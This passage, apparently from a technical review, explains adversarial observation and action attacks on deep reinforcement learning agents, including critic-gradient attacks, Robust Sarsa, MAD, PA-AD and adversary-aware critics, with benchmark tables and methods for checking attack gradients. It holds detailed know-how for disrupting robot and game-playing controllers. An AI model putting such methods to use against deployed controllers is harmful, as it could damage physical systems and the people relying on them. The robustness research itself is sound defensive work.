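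In some cases the data do not determine the slope at all. In the earlier one-step example, the reward is 10 − 3u − (a − w)² and the policy is a = w + 0.2. If the agent never deviates from this policy, every recorded reward equals 9.96 − 3u. A critic that outputs 9.96 − 3u fits the records perfectly, but so does one that outputs

9.96 − 3u + 5(a − w − 0.2).

The true slope in a is −0.4, but the flat critic gives 0 and the tilted critic gives 5. An attacker who relied on the tilted critic would lower the observed w by 0.5, and the agent would lose 0.05. Raising the observed w by the same amount would have made the agent lose 0.45.

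Exploration reduces this problem. DDPG adds noise to its actions during training, and PPO samples its actions from a distribution, so their data include some actions other than the preferred one. But most of these actions are close to the preferred one, and the attacker may push the agent much further from it.

### States and actions outside the data

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested the value networks of PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO) on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. These networks learn from targets that combine observed rewards with their own earlier estimates. They matched such targets closely, even on held-out data. But their estimates of the true returns were off by about 50 per cent on held-out data, though close on the training data.

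A critic's error distorts its gradient when the percentage error varies from state to state, because that variation adds a slope of its own. If the critic always output 1.5 times the true value, the error would not matter to an attacker, because the gradient would be 1.5 times as long as the true one but point in the same direction.

PPO can tolerate such errors because it uses V mainly as a baseline, which it subtracts from the returns to make its updates less noisy. In the basic form of the method, subtracting any function of the state leaves the expected update unchanged. Agents that Ilyas and colleagues trained without a baseline received almost ten times less reward, so even an inaccurate value network helped a great deal. An attacker who minimises V(s′), however, relies on the network's estimates at false observations s′. These may combine readings that never occur together, and nothing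 in training makes the network accurate on such combinations.

Holding the critic's state input at the true state, as Liu and colleagues do, avoids unfamiliar states but not unfamiliar actions.

### Gradients that vanish

A network can also respond strongly to a perturbation while its gradient is zero. Suppose a motor's torque is

a = tanh(50(w − 0.1)),

where w is a sensor reading and tanh squashes the result to between −1 and 1. At a true reading of 0.3, the torque is tanh(10), which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to exactly 1. The gradient, calculated from that output, is then exactly 0. But if the attacker lowers the reading by 0.25, the torque becomes −0.99, and the motor runs backwards at almost full power.

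A gradient attack that starts at the true reading never moves. Random noise of up to 0.25 in either direction would reverse the motor 10 per cent of the time, and an attacker who tried ten random readings would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding one that reverses it.

A small gradient is less of a problem than a zero gradient. At a reading of 0.2, the gradient is only about 0.009, but the sign function turns it into a full step in the correct direction.

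Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs, and these units pass back no gradient while they are inactive. An agent that rounds its readings before using them also passes back no gradient, even if a change of one rounding step would alter its action. Researchers call such hidden gradients obfuscated gradients, and Zhang and colleagues list them among the reasons a critic attack can fail. A failed attack on such an agent is weak evidence that the agent is robust.

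### Narrow dips in the critic

A false dip in the critic, the problem Zhang and colleagues describe, can send an attack the wrong way. Suppose the true Q rises by 2 for every unit of torque, so the attacker should lower the torque. The critic has learned this slope, but it also has a false dip, 0.5 deep and 0.02 wide. The agent's torque is just inside the dip's lower edge, where the critic's estimate falls by 0.5 over the next 0.01 units of torque, so an attacker following the gradient would raise the torque.

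The true slope is 2, but the critic's is about −48, so the attacker raises the torque. With small steps, the attack settles at the bottom of the dip, where the critic predicts that the return has fallen by about 0.48 but the true return has risen by 0.02. With large steps, the attack may jump over the dip, but it still moves the torque in the wrong direction. Raising the torque by 0.5 would increase the true return by 1, while lowering the torque by the same amount would reduce the return by 1.

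The dip barely affects the average training error because it covers so few actions. It can still trap a search, because the attack looks specifically for actions that the critic rates badly. A more thorough search is more likely to find a dip.

### Training a new critic for the attack

An attacker who has the policy doesn't need the critic that came with it. Since the finished policy no longer changes, the attacker can run it and learn its action-value function from scratch. Zhang and colleagues call their version Robust Sarsa. Sarsa is an older learning method named after the five items it uses in each update: state, action, reward, next state and next action. The procedure is as follows:

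1. Run the fixed policy and record a batch of these five items.
2. Calculate the squared temporal-difference gap δ² for each record.
3. For each recorded action a, bound the largest squared change in Q̂ that a small change in a could cause.
4. Update the critic's weights to reduce the sum of the two quantities, with a weight λ on the bound.
5. Repeat with new batches, gradually enlarging the permitted change in the action from zero to its maximum.
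6. Use the finished critic in the corrected critic attack, which looks for a false observation s′ that minimises Q̂(s₀, π(s′)).

Written as a formula, the critic minimises

Σ δ² + λ Σ max [ Q̂(s, â) − Q̂(s, a) ]²,

where the maximum is over actions â close to a. Zhang and colleagues give the example of changing each entry of the action by at most 0.05 when actions run from 0 to 1.

Finding the exact maximum for a neural network is hard, and gradient steps might miss it, especially if the critic has many narrow dips. Zhang and colleagues instead use convex relaxation, which replaces the network's non-linear units with simpler bounds to calculate an upper bound on the maximum. Lowering this upper bound guarantees that the maximum is low too.

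The penalty works well on the false dip in the torque example. Within 0.05 of the agent's torque, the critic's estimate changes by up to 0.48, which gives a penalty of about 0.23. Without the dip, the true slope changes the estimate by at most 0.1, for a penalty of 0.01. Removing the dip therefore reduces the penalty much more than flattening the true slope would, and it need not worsen the critic's fit to the recorded returns.

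But if λ is too large, the critic loses its true slope as well. The best value depends on the agent, so Zhang and colleagues trained critics with several values of λ and kept the critic whose attack gave the agent the lowest return.

The attack still needs the policy's weights, because the gradient has to pass from the action back to the observation. An attacker who could change the actions directly would need only Q̂, and could learn it by watching the agent and its environment. Zhang and colleagues mention this black-box version but do not test it.

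The penalty removes unwanted slopes from the critic but cannot add useful ones that are missing. In the one-step example, it would favour the flat critic over the tilted one. This would stop the attacker from going the wrong way but leave it with no gradient to follow.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski's algorithm, MAGE (model-based action-gradient-estimator policy optimization), trains the critic's slope directly. It learns a differentiable model of the environment and uses it to calculate how the value error δ changes with the action. It then minimises the length of the slope error ∇ₐδ plus 0.2 times the size of δ. They included δ because minimising the slope error alone tended to get stuck at useless solutions. MAGE takes about twice as long to train as a comparable method that fits only values. They designed it to train agents and did not test it in attacks, but the slope it trains is the quantity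 an attacker needs.

### What new critics did to PPO agents

Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on PPO agents with L-infinity budgets of 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid and 0.05 for Walker2d, in normalised units. The table gives the mean return over 50 episodes. "Plain critic" means a newly trained Sarsa critic without the penalty, and "robust critic" means Robust Sarsa.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack | Plain critic | Robust critic |
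|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 2,757 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 2,225 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 716 | 1,036 |

The critic attack, which used the critic from training, substantially reduced the return only on Hopper. On Walker2d, the return was slightly higher than under random noise. On Humanoid, it was about 150 lower than under noise, but still higher than with no attack. The same Humanoid agent lost 86 per cent of its return when the attacker used a new plain critic.

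The attacks in that comparison used different objectives as well as different value estimates, so the comparison does not show that PPO's own critic was poor. The critic attack minimised V(s′), which is the wrong objective for a false observation, whereas the Sarsa attacks minimised Q̂(s₀, π(s′)).

The two Sarsa attacks have the same objective, so comparing them gives a better test of the critic's slope. On Hopper, the attack with the plain critic left a return of 2,757, only about 1.2 standard errors below the result for random noise, so the right objective helped little with a poor critic. Adding the penalty cut the return to 779. On Walker2d, it cut the return from 2,225 to 914. The standard deviation between episodes also fell, from 604 to 33 on Hopper and from 1,439 to 54 on Walker2d, which suggests that the plain critic misled the attacker in some episodes and not in others.

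Two details could exaggerate the benefit. Robust Sarsa was tried with several values of λ, and the table shows its best result. Also, the paper's comparison of the two Sarsa attacks gives Hopper's budget as 0.05, while its main results give 0.075. The Robust Sarsa return is identical in both places, so one of the budgets is probably a misprint. But if the plain attack had the smaller budget, the Hopper comparison would be unfair. The Walker2d comparison doesn't have this problem because its budget is 0.05 in both places.

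On Humanoid the penalty made the attack weaker, leaving a return of 1,036 instead of 716. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why, but the number of motors may matter. If each entry of the action can change by up to ρ, the largest change in Q̂ is roughly ρ times the sum of the absolute slopes, and the penalty is the square of this. Reducing a small slope by a given amount lowers the penalty as much as reducing a large one, so small but genuine slopes are likely to disappear first. Humanoid may lose more of these slopes than Hopper, because it has 17 action entries and Hopper has 3.

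This can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty strengthened the attack on a different Humanoid agent, trained with a defence, and lowered that agent's return from 6,241 to 4,707. An attacker should include λ = 0 among the values to try.

### Separating the critic from the objective

DDPG has its own critic for Q, so all the critic-based attacks on it can use the correct objective. Any difference between these attacks must come from the critics. The next table gives mean returns over 50 episodes for the DDPG agents described earlier, with the same budgets.

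| Task | No attack | Random noise | Critic from training | Plain critic | Robust critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 | 1,473 | 187 | 700 | 336 |
| Hopper | 3,302 | 3,086 | 2,504 | 1,362 | 606 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |
| Reacher | −4.37 | −8.71 | −24.35 | −24.11 | −21.74 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 | 1,828 | 1,301 | 951 | 959 |

With the correct objective, the critic from training did more damage than noise on every task except the pendulum, although its lead on Walker2d is only about two standard errors. PPO's critic attack did real damage on only one of three tasks. The wrong objective is therefore a likely cause of its failures on Walker2d and Humanoid, but this comparison doesn't prove it because the agents, the training algorithms and most of the tasks differ. A direct test would attack the same PPO agent by minimising V(s′) with a newly trained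 value network.

Critic quality also matters on its own. On the pendulum, attacks guided by the critic from training or the plain critic left the agent with a perfect score of 1,000, but attacks guided by the robust critic reduced it to 92. The agent was vulnerable at this budget even though the attacks using the first two critics didn't show it. On Hopper, each change of critic roughly halved the return.

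On Ant and Reacher, though, attacks using the critic from training did more damage than Robust Sarsa, possibly because that critic had learned from more varied actions. DDPG explores by adding noise to its actions and trains its critic on up to a million past transitions. Robust Sarsa trains a new critic on rollouts of the finished policy, which is deterministic and takes only one action in each state, so the new critic can learn about other actions only by generalising from similar states. An attacker could add small random changes to the recorded actions, provided that the next action a′ in δ still comes from the policy under attack.

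### When a defence looks stronger than it is

An agent that withstands a weak attack may seem more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues trained some PPO agents with a defence that penalises changes in the action when the observation changes slightly. One defended Hopper agent earned a return of 3,523 without an attack and 3,666 under the critic attack. An attack using a new plain critic left its return at 3,643, but the Robust Sarsa attack reduced it to 1,403.

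The defence helped, since the ordinary agent had a return of only 779 under the same attack. But a tester who had used only the critic attack would have concluded that false observations within the budget did the defended agent no harm, although they could reduce its return by 60 per cent. The defended Walker2d agent shows a similar gap, with a return of 5,019 under the critic attack and 2,606 under Robust Sarsa.

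The defence may make a poor critic even less useful to the attacker. If the attack can barely move the policy's action, the attacker has to choose among very similar actions. The true Q changes little across them, so local errors in the critic can outweigh the true slope.

A weak attack can even reverse the ranking of two agents. Under the critic attack, the ordinary DDPG agent for the pendulum kept its full score of 1,000 while a defended one fell to 423, so the defence appeared to do harm. Under Robust Sarsa, the ordinary agent scored 92 and the defended one 832. The defended agent is ahead when each is judged by its worst result, 423 against 92. Neither attack was stronger against both agents, so a tester needs to run several attacks and report each agent's lowest return.

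Every such result is an upper limit on the agent's return under the worst possible attack. The defended Hopper agent's return of 1,403 is more informative than 3,666, but a better attack might lower it further.

An attack that fails against a finished agent can still do harm in training. The critic attack hardly affected the ordinary PPO agent on Walker2d. Yet when Zhang and colleagues trained agents under that attack at half of the time steps, the Walker2d agent earned a reward of −11 and the Hopper agent 174, even with no attack during the test.

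### Checking a gradient before relying on it

The easiest check is to compare the attack with random noise that uses the full budget, over enough episodes to distinguish the two averages. PPO's critic attack on Walker2d and the plain Sarsa attack on Hopper both fail this check.

A failed comparison doesn't show the cause. To narrow it down, the tester can generate random false observations and give the agent the one with the lowest Q̂(s₀, π(s′)). If this does more damage than the gradient attack, the critic's values are useful and its gradient is the problem, perhaps because the policy is saturated. If it does no more damage than random noise chosen without the critic, the values themselves are probably wrong, or the budget is too small to hurt the agent.

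Finite differences test the gradient without using backpropagation. For a direction d of length 1 and a distance h, the tester calculates

[ Q̂(s₀, π(s₀ + hd)) − Q̂(s₀, π(s₀ − hd)) ] / 2h

and compares it with the dot product of d and the computed gradient. It is worth trying several distances, from very small ones up to the size of the budget. A mismatch at small distances suggests a programming error, rounding, or a point where the slope jumps. If the two agree at small distances but not at large ones, the gradient is correct at the starting point but unreliable over the whole perturbation.

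In the motor example, the policy's gradient is 0, but the finite difference of the torque with h = 0.25 is about 4. In the torque example, moving the torque itself by 0.5 in each direction gives a slope of 2, even though the critic's gradient inside the dip is −48. But finite differences compare the critic only with itself, so the tilted critic in the one-step example would pass at every distance.

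Real rollouts compare the critic with what actually happens. In a simulator that can save and restore its state, the tester can do the following:

1. Save a few hundred states from ordinary episodes.
2. At each saved state s₀, compute the false observation s′ and the predicted loss, Q̂(s₀, π(s₀)) − Q̂(s₀, π(s′)).
3. Restore the state, apply the action π(s′) for one step, let the policy continue with correct observations, and record the discounted return.
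4. Restore the state again and repeat the rollout with the action π(s₀).
5. Compare the measured difference in return with the predicted loss.

If both the simulator and the policy are deterministic, one rollout of each kind is enough. Otherwise the test can need many rollouts. If returns from the same state have a standard deviation of 500, the tester needs about 800 rollouts of each kind to measure a difference of 50 with a standard error of 25. Using the same random numbers for both kinds usually reduces the number needed.

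Rollouts can also measure directly how the return changes with the action. The tester raises and lowers each entry of the action by a small amount and checks whether the return changes in the direction the critic predicts. In a deterministic simulator, this takes two rollouts per entry, or 6 for Hopper and 34 for Humanoid at each state. The test doesn't use the policy's Jacobian, so wrong signs point to an error in the critic rather than a saturated policy.

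Sometimes the predicted and measured losses agree, but the attack still does little damage over whole episodes. The attacked agent may be visiting states that ordinary episodes rarely reach, so the tester should repeat the rollouts from states saved during the attack.

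## Attacks that need no critic or that plan ahead

An attacker who doesn't trust any critic can ignore values and change the victim's actions as much as possible. Even a perfect critic estimates Q as if the agent will act undisturbed after the current step, but most attackers keep interfering. Newer attacks therefore learn what happens when the interference continues.

### Changing the action as much as possible

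Zhang and colleagues introduced the maximal action difference (MAD) attack alongside Robust Sarsa. The attacker looks for the false observation s′ that maximises

KL( π(· | s₀) ‖ π(· | s′) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The PPO agents in their robot experiments draw each action from a normal distribution. A network computes its mean μ(s), and its covariance matrix Σ is the same in every state. The attacker then maximises

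( μ(s′) − μ(s₀) )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( μ(s′) − μ(s₀) ).

The objective gives more weight to a change in a motor's torque when the policy's standard deviation for that torque is small. If one torque has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another has 0.5, shifting the first by 0.2 adds 4 to the objective, while shifting the second by 0.5 adds 1. DDPG's policy is deterministic, so the objective weights every motor equally.

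The MAD attack is based on Zhang and colleagues' bound on the total loss, which guarantees a small loss when the original and perturbed action distributions are close. But the loss can also be small when they are far apart. In the one-step example with the policy a = w + 0.2, raising or lowering the observed w by 0.5 changes the action by the same amount, so the two perturbations score equally under the MAD objective. Raising the observed w reduces the agent's reward by 0.45, while lowering it reduces the reward by 0.05.

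The table gives mean returns for the ordinary PPO agents over 50 episodes, with the same budgets as before.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | MAD and Robust Sarsa combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

On Humanoid, MAD did almost as much damage as Robust Sarsa, although it uses no information about rewards. On Walker2d it did about as much damage as noise, even though the agent was vulnerable to Robust Sarsa. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) attacked PPO agents released by Zhang and colleagues and compared MAD with noise that used the full budget. On Walker2d, the agent's return was 2,869 under MAD and 3,007 under noise, a gap well within sampling error. Evidently, large changes to this robot's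 actions are not always harmful.

### When the policy can replace the critic

The policy's probabilities may already show which actions are bad. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, starts from the correct one-step objective for a false observation, which is to minimise

Σₐ π(a | s′) Q(s₀, a).

Wang then assumes that the policy is optimal and that its probabilities are a softmax of the Q values:

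π(a | s₀) = exp( Q(s₀, a) / τ ) / Z.

Here τ is a positive number that may differ between states, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q(s₀, a) = τ log π(a | s₀) + τ log Z, so the objective becomes

τ Σₐ π(a | s′) log π(a | s₀) + τ log Z.

Neither τ nor Z depends on s′. Minimising the expected Q value is therefore the same as maximising the cross-entropy,

−Σₐ π(a | s′) log π(a | s₀),

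and the attacker can compute this from the policy alone.

Suppose three actions have Q values of 10, 9 and 0, and τ is 1. Their negative log probabilities are 0.31, 1.31 and 10.31. The second and third exceed the first by 1 and 10, which is exactly how much lower their Q values are. The attacker can therefore calculate the loss in Q from each mistake using the policy's probabilities.

However, an optimal policy doesn't have to satisfy the softmax relation. A deterministic policy can also be optimal, and it gives the best action a probability of 1 and every other action a probability of 0, no matter how bad that action is. The relation holds for a policy that maximizes reward at a fixed level of randomness in each state. Wang treats a deterministic policy as the limit as τ approaches zero.

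Trained networks may be far from that ideal. Once an action becomes very unlikely, a PPO agent rarely samples it, so training does little to make its exact probability match its Q value. Wang accepts that the relation may not hold early in training but expects the policy to approach it later.

Wang's experiments don't test this. They used PPO agents on three Atari games and averaged each return over 2,500 episodes. All the gradient attacks almost disabled the ordinary agents, so the attacks were hard to rank on those agents. In Space Invaders, the cross-entropy attack was clearly stronger against some agents trained to resist attacks. But the rival attack, which tries to make the agent take the action with the lowest Q value, used the policy's probabilities to identify that action, so it relied on the same softmax assumption.

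The robot experiments provide a better test. For a normal distribution with fixed covariance, the cross-entropy is a constant plus half of the MAD objective, so the two attacks are identical. If the softmax relation held for the PPO agent on Walker2d, MAD would minimise the expected Q value at every step. Robust Sarsa has the same one-step goal but uses an imperfect estimate of Q, so it should have no systematic advantage. Yet the agent's return was 914 under Robust Sarsa and 4,469 under MAD.

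The comparison isn't conclusive, because MAD's search may have missed the best perturbation and returns also depend on later states. Still, the gap is too large to safely assume that the relation holds. There is also reason to expect it to fail for these agents. Because Σ never changes, the relation requires that when Q falls as actions move away from the mean, its relative sensitivity to each motor is the same in every state. A walking robot probably needs precision in different joints when it lands and when it pushes off.

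### Why the worst step may not belong to the worst plan

Even the true Q function can mislead an attacker who plans to keep attacking. A robot at a fork can take a cliff path, which earns an undiscounted reward of 10, or cross a field, which earns 6. It normally takes the cliff path, where one false observation can make it fall and earn nothing. In the field, the worst false observation reduces its reward to 5.

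| Choice at the fork | Return if nobody interferes later | Return if the attacker also interferes at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff path | 10 | 0 |
| Field | 6 | 5 |

An attacker who follows the ordinary Q function sends the robot into the field, because the field's value of 6 is lower than the cliff path's 10, and then reduces its return to 5. A better attacker leaves the robot alone at the fork and makes it fall from the cliff path. MAD fails in the same way as the first attack here, because it also steers the robot away from its usual choice.

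The Bellman equation for the optimal adversary accounts for the later interference. Writing s⁺ for the next state, Zhang and colleagues give it as

Ṽ\*(s) = min over s′ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s′) · Σₛ₊ p(s⁺ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s⁺) + γ Ṽ\*(s⁺) ].

The policy π is fixed, and the minimum is over the false observations the attacker may use. An attacker who knew the environment's probabilities could start from any estimate of Ṽ\* and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the estimates converged to the correct values. In the example, Ṽ\* is 0 on the cliff path and 5 in the field, so it is 0 at the fork.

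The ordinary critic attack uses V in place of Ṽ\* on the right-hand side. This is correct when the attacker falsifies only one observation. For sustained attacks, Sun and colleagues use small examples like this one to prove that four common objectives can fail to produce the strongest attack: making the best action less likely, making the worst action more likely, minimising Q, and maximising the change in the policy.

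### Learning which way to push the policy

Finding the optimal adversary is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's action is the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. Four of the researchers who developed Robust Sarsa used this idea in a 2021 attack that Sun and colleagues call SA-RL. The attack suits robots with a few dozen sensor readings, but on Atari the attacker would have to learn to choose tens of thousands of pixel values at every step.

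PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), the attack Sun and colleagues propose, reduces the number of choices. A trained network, the director, decides how the victim's behaviour should change, and a gradient calculation finds an observation that causes the change. Sun and colleagues call this calculation the "actor", but it is not the victim's actor network. At each time step during training, the following happens:

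1. The director receives the true state and chooses a target for the policy.
2. The attacker calculates which small change to the observation would move the policy towards the target, and shifts each input by the full ε in that direction.
3. The victim acts on the false observation and receives a reward r.
4. The director receives −r and uses it to improve its later choices.

For a DQN agent, the target is one of the available actions, and the gradient step raises that action's probability relative to the most likely alternative. For a robot with a deterministic policy, the target is a list of motor commands, and the step moves the policy's output closer to those commands.

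If the victim chooses among a few actions at random, the target d has one number for each action, and the numbers add up to zero. In the corridor, −1 for right and +1 for left would mean moving probability from right to left. The attacker then maximises

‖π(· | s′) − π(· | s₀)‖ + λ cos( π(· | s′) − π(· | s₀), d ),

where the cosine is largest when the probabilities change in the chosen direction. Sun and colleagues set λ to 1, and other values between 0.2 and 5 made little difference. At the true observation the change is zero and has no direction, so the calculation has to start slightly away from it.

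The director doesn't have to choose how far to push. If the attacker changes the probabilities in one state along a straight line, the victim's value either never rises or never falls. Going as far as the budget allows in the right direction is therefore at least as damaging as stopping earlier. Sun and colleagues use this to prove that an optimal director produces an optimal attack. The proof assumes the observation search is solved exactly, but the experiments use a single fast-gradient-sign step and a director that may not have found the best plan.

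In their Atari experiments, they scaled pixel values to the range 0 to 1 and averaged returns over 1,000 episodes. The table shows four of the seven games they tested with DQN agents. Huang and colleagues' attack makes the best action less likely, and the lowest-Q attack uses the agent's own Q network.

| Game | ε | No attack | Huang and colleagues | Lowest Q | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
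| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |

PA-AD reduced the agent's score to the lowest possible on Pong and RoadRunner. Its lead was less clear on Seaquest, where it left the DQN agent with 2,304 points, compared with 2,337 for a version of Huang and colleagues' attack with momentum. The lowest-Q attack was weaker than the simpler attack by Huang and colleagues on three of the four games in the table. Such small budgets may often not have been enough to make the agent choose the worst action.

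SA-RL also plans ahead, but it barely affected the Atari agents after the same number of training steps as PA-AD. Planning helped little while the attacker still had to learn how to alter a whole image. On the robot tasks, where observations are much smaller, both methods worked. The next table gives mean returns for ordinary PPO agents over 50 episodes.

| Task | ε | No attack | Full-budget noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
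|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Both planning attacks beat Robust Sarsa on every robot, which suggests that looking ahead helps. But the comparison somewhat favours PA-AD, because its results come from the strongest of 50 trained attackers, while Robust Sarsa's come from the best of 30 critics. This difference could matter on Walker2d, where the methods are fairly close, but it could hardly matter on Ant.

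PA-AD also exposed weaknesses in defended agents. An Ant agent trained with the defence by Zhang and colleagues, which penalises changes in the action, had a return of 2,511 under SA-RL but −1,296 under PA-AD. Sun and colleagues then trained agents alongside a PA-AD attacker. Their Hopper agent had a return of 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL, so testing it only against the attack used in training would overstate its robustness.

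### A critic that expects further interference

An attacker can also correct the critic itself. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, do this for attacks on actions. The agent observes the true state and chooses an action, but the attacker adds a change δ before the environment receives it. Each entry of δ is at most ε in size. For a deterministic policy, their adversary-aware Q function satisfies

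Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ min over δ of Q_adv(s⁺, π(s⁺) + δ) ].

The ordinary Bellman equation uses Q(s⁺, π(s⁺)) in the final term. Taking the minimum instead accounts for the worst interference at the next step and, because Q_adv appears on both sides, at every later step. Nie and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the value under the optimal attack.

To attack a finished agent, they train a Q_adv network for that agent and budget. During this training, the attacker continually perturbs the agent's actions to minimise the current Q_adv estimate, and the network learns from the resulting rewards. The attacker then takes 30 gradient steps to find the δ that minimises Q_adv(s, π(s) + δ). The gradient step printed for their training method has the wrong sign, so it would raise Q_adv. Wang's algorithm contains a similar error.

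Nie and colleagues compared this attack with one that minimises an ordinary Q function, also trained specifically for the victim. They attacked PPO agents and agents trained with TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), a version of DDPG with two critics. Actions ran from −1 to 1, and ε was 0.15 for Ant and 0.2 for the other robots. The table gives mean returns over ten training seeds. The noise added or subtracted the full ε at random.

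| Agent and task | No attack | Full-strength noise | Ordinary Q | Adversary-aware Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 2,964 | 1,876 | 540 | −114 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,324 | 3,992 | 2,511 | 1,319 |
| PPO, Hopper | 3,180 | 2,713 | 1,551 | 1,473 |
| TD3, Ant | 5,548 | 4,656 | 3,435 | 719 |
| TD3, Walker2d | 3,953 | 3,581 | 1,938 | 740 |
| TD3, Hopper | 3,155 | 2,134 | 1,110 | 621 |
| TD3, HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 7,661 | 5,984 | 2,941 |

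This comparison isolates planning better than the one between PA-AD and Robust Sarsa, because both of its attackers use a Q function to choose the same kind of perturbation. The adversary-aware version did more damage in every case, though the difference for PPO on Hopper is negligible. The largest gains, for TD3 on Ant and HalfCheetah, are at least four standard errors. Some of the advantage may come from the training data, because the adversary-aware network learns from states the agent reaches under attack, where an ordinary Q function may be inaccurate.

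These results don't show how well the method would work with false observations. An action attacker can choose any δ within the budget, while a false observation can only produce actions that the policy gives for some nearby state. The same idea applies if the attacker takes the minimum of Q_adv(s⁺, π(s′)) over all permitted false observations s′ of s⁺. The corrected critic attack could then use this critic, whose gradient would account for later interference.

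Nie and colleagues mainly use Q_adv for defence, training the policy to do well under both the ordinary and the adversary-aware critic. In a maze, an ordinary TD3 agent followed a path close to the walls, where a small push could cause a collision, while the defended agent stayed farther away. Under the strongest attack, the defence raised PPO's return on Hopper from 1,473 to 2,575, but it raised TD3's on HalfCheetah only from 2,941 to 3,228, a gain within the margin of error.

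### What each attack requires

The attacks need different kinds of access, and the ones that plan ahead move most of the work to a training phase before the attack.

| Attack | Access to the victim | Experience needed beforehand | Work at each attacked step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | Policy weights | None | Several gradient steps through the policy |
| Cross-entropy attack | Policy weights | None | 7 gradient steps through the policy in Wang's tests |
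| Robust Sarsa | Policy weights | Ordinary episodes of the finished policy | Several gradient steps through the policy and critic |
| SA-RL | Control of observations, but no weights | A training run under attack | One pass through the attacker's network |
| PA-AD | Policy weights and control of observations | A training run under attack | One pass through the director and one gradient step |
| Adversary-aware Q | The chosen actions and control over them | A training run under attack | 30 gradient steps through the Q network |

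On Atari, Sun and colleagues trained the director for 5 million frames against DQN agents that had trained for 6 million. With A2C, a synchronous version of A3C, the director and the victim each trained for 10 million. Learning the attack took about as much experience as learning the game, and choosing the best of 50 attackers, as they did for the robots, multiplies the experience needed. In a simulator, this mainly takes computing time. An attacker who had to practise on a physical robot would have to disrupt it many thousands of times first, and would probably be better off with MAD or with a critic learned from the robot's ordinary behaviour.

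## Agents that see images or plan with a learned world model

A robot's critic often takes joint angles and speeds as direct inputs, so an attacker can differentiate the critic's output with respect to each one. An agent with a camera first converts the image into an internal representation, which may also include information from earlier images. To reach the pixels, the attacker has to backpropagate the critic's gradient through the computation that produced this representation.

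### Gradients through an encoder and a memory

The part of the network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers is called an encoder. Let f be that list and E the table of rates at which each entry of f changes with each pixel. By the chain rule,

gradient of V(f) with respect to the image = Eᵀ ∇V(f).

If f₀ comes from the true image and f′ from the false one, the corrected objective has the gradient

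gradient of Q(f₀, π(f′)) = Eᵀ Jᵀ ∇ₐQ(f₀, a),

where J is now the policy's Jacobian with respect to f. Both gradients contain Eᵀ, so a steep slope in the critic is useless to the attacker if small changes to the pixels barely move f in that direction.

Memory further complicates world-model agents. A world model is a network that learns to predict how the environment will respond to actions. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dreamer-family agents use one. At each step, the agent combines the encoded image with its previous internal state and its last action to form a new latent state. The actor and the critic both take this state as input and learn from sequences that the world model generates.

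A false image therefore affects later decisions even if every later image is correct. Suppose a memory keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step and adds 10 per cent of the new reading. Raising one reading by 1 shifts the memory by 0.1, and 0.035 of that shift remains ten steps later. Raising every reading by 1 eventually shifts the memory by 1, while alternately raising and lowering the readings by 1 shifts it by 0.1 at first and by about 0.05 in the long run. An attacker may do better with a consistent perturbation than with one that changes direction at every frame.

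Memory also means that Q(f₀, π(f′)) only approximates the return after a single false observation. The agent continues from a corrupted latent state, so its later actions may be wrong too.

In a Dreamer agent, lowering V(f′) harms the agent only if the same change in the latent state also makes the actor choose a worse action. Some other world-model agents, such as TD-MPC2, plan at every step and use learned values to compare plans, so a false value can change their actions directly.

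Dreamer's critic doesn't take an action as input, but an attacker could use the world model to estimate Q(f₀, π(f′)). The attacker would keep a second copy of the latent state, updated with the true images, and use the model to predict the reward and next latent state after the action π(f′). The estimate is the predicted reward plus γ times the critic's value for that next state. The value attack in ARB4WM instead minimises V at the false latent state.

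Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested this attack and four others on four Dreamer-style agents in 20 simulated tasks. Two of the others target the policy, one moves the latent state away from its correct value, and one makes the latent state inconsistent with the model's prediction. The researchers found that attacks on values, latent states and predictions could be as damaging as attacks on the policy, and that early perturbations were especially harmful. Lasting errors in memory could explain why early perturbations did more harm, but a robot without memory would also lose most of its reward if it fell early.

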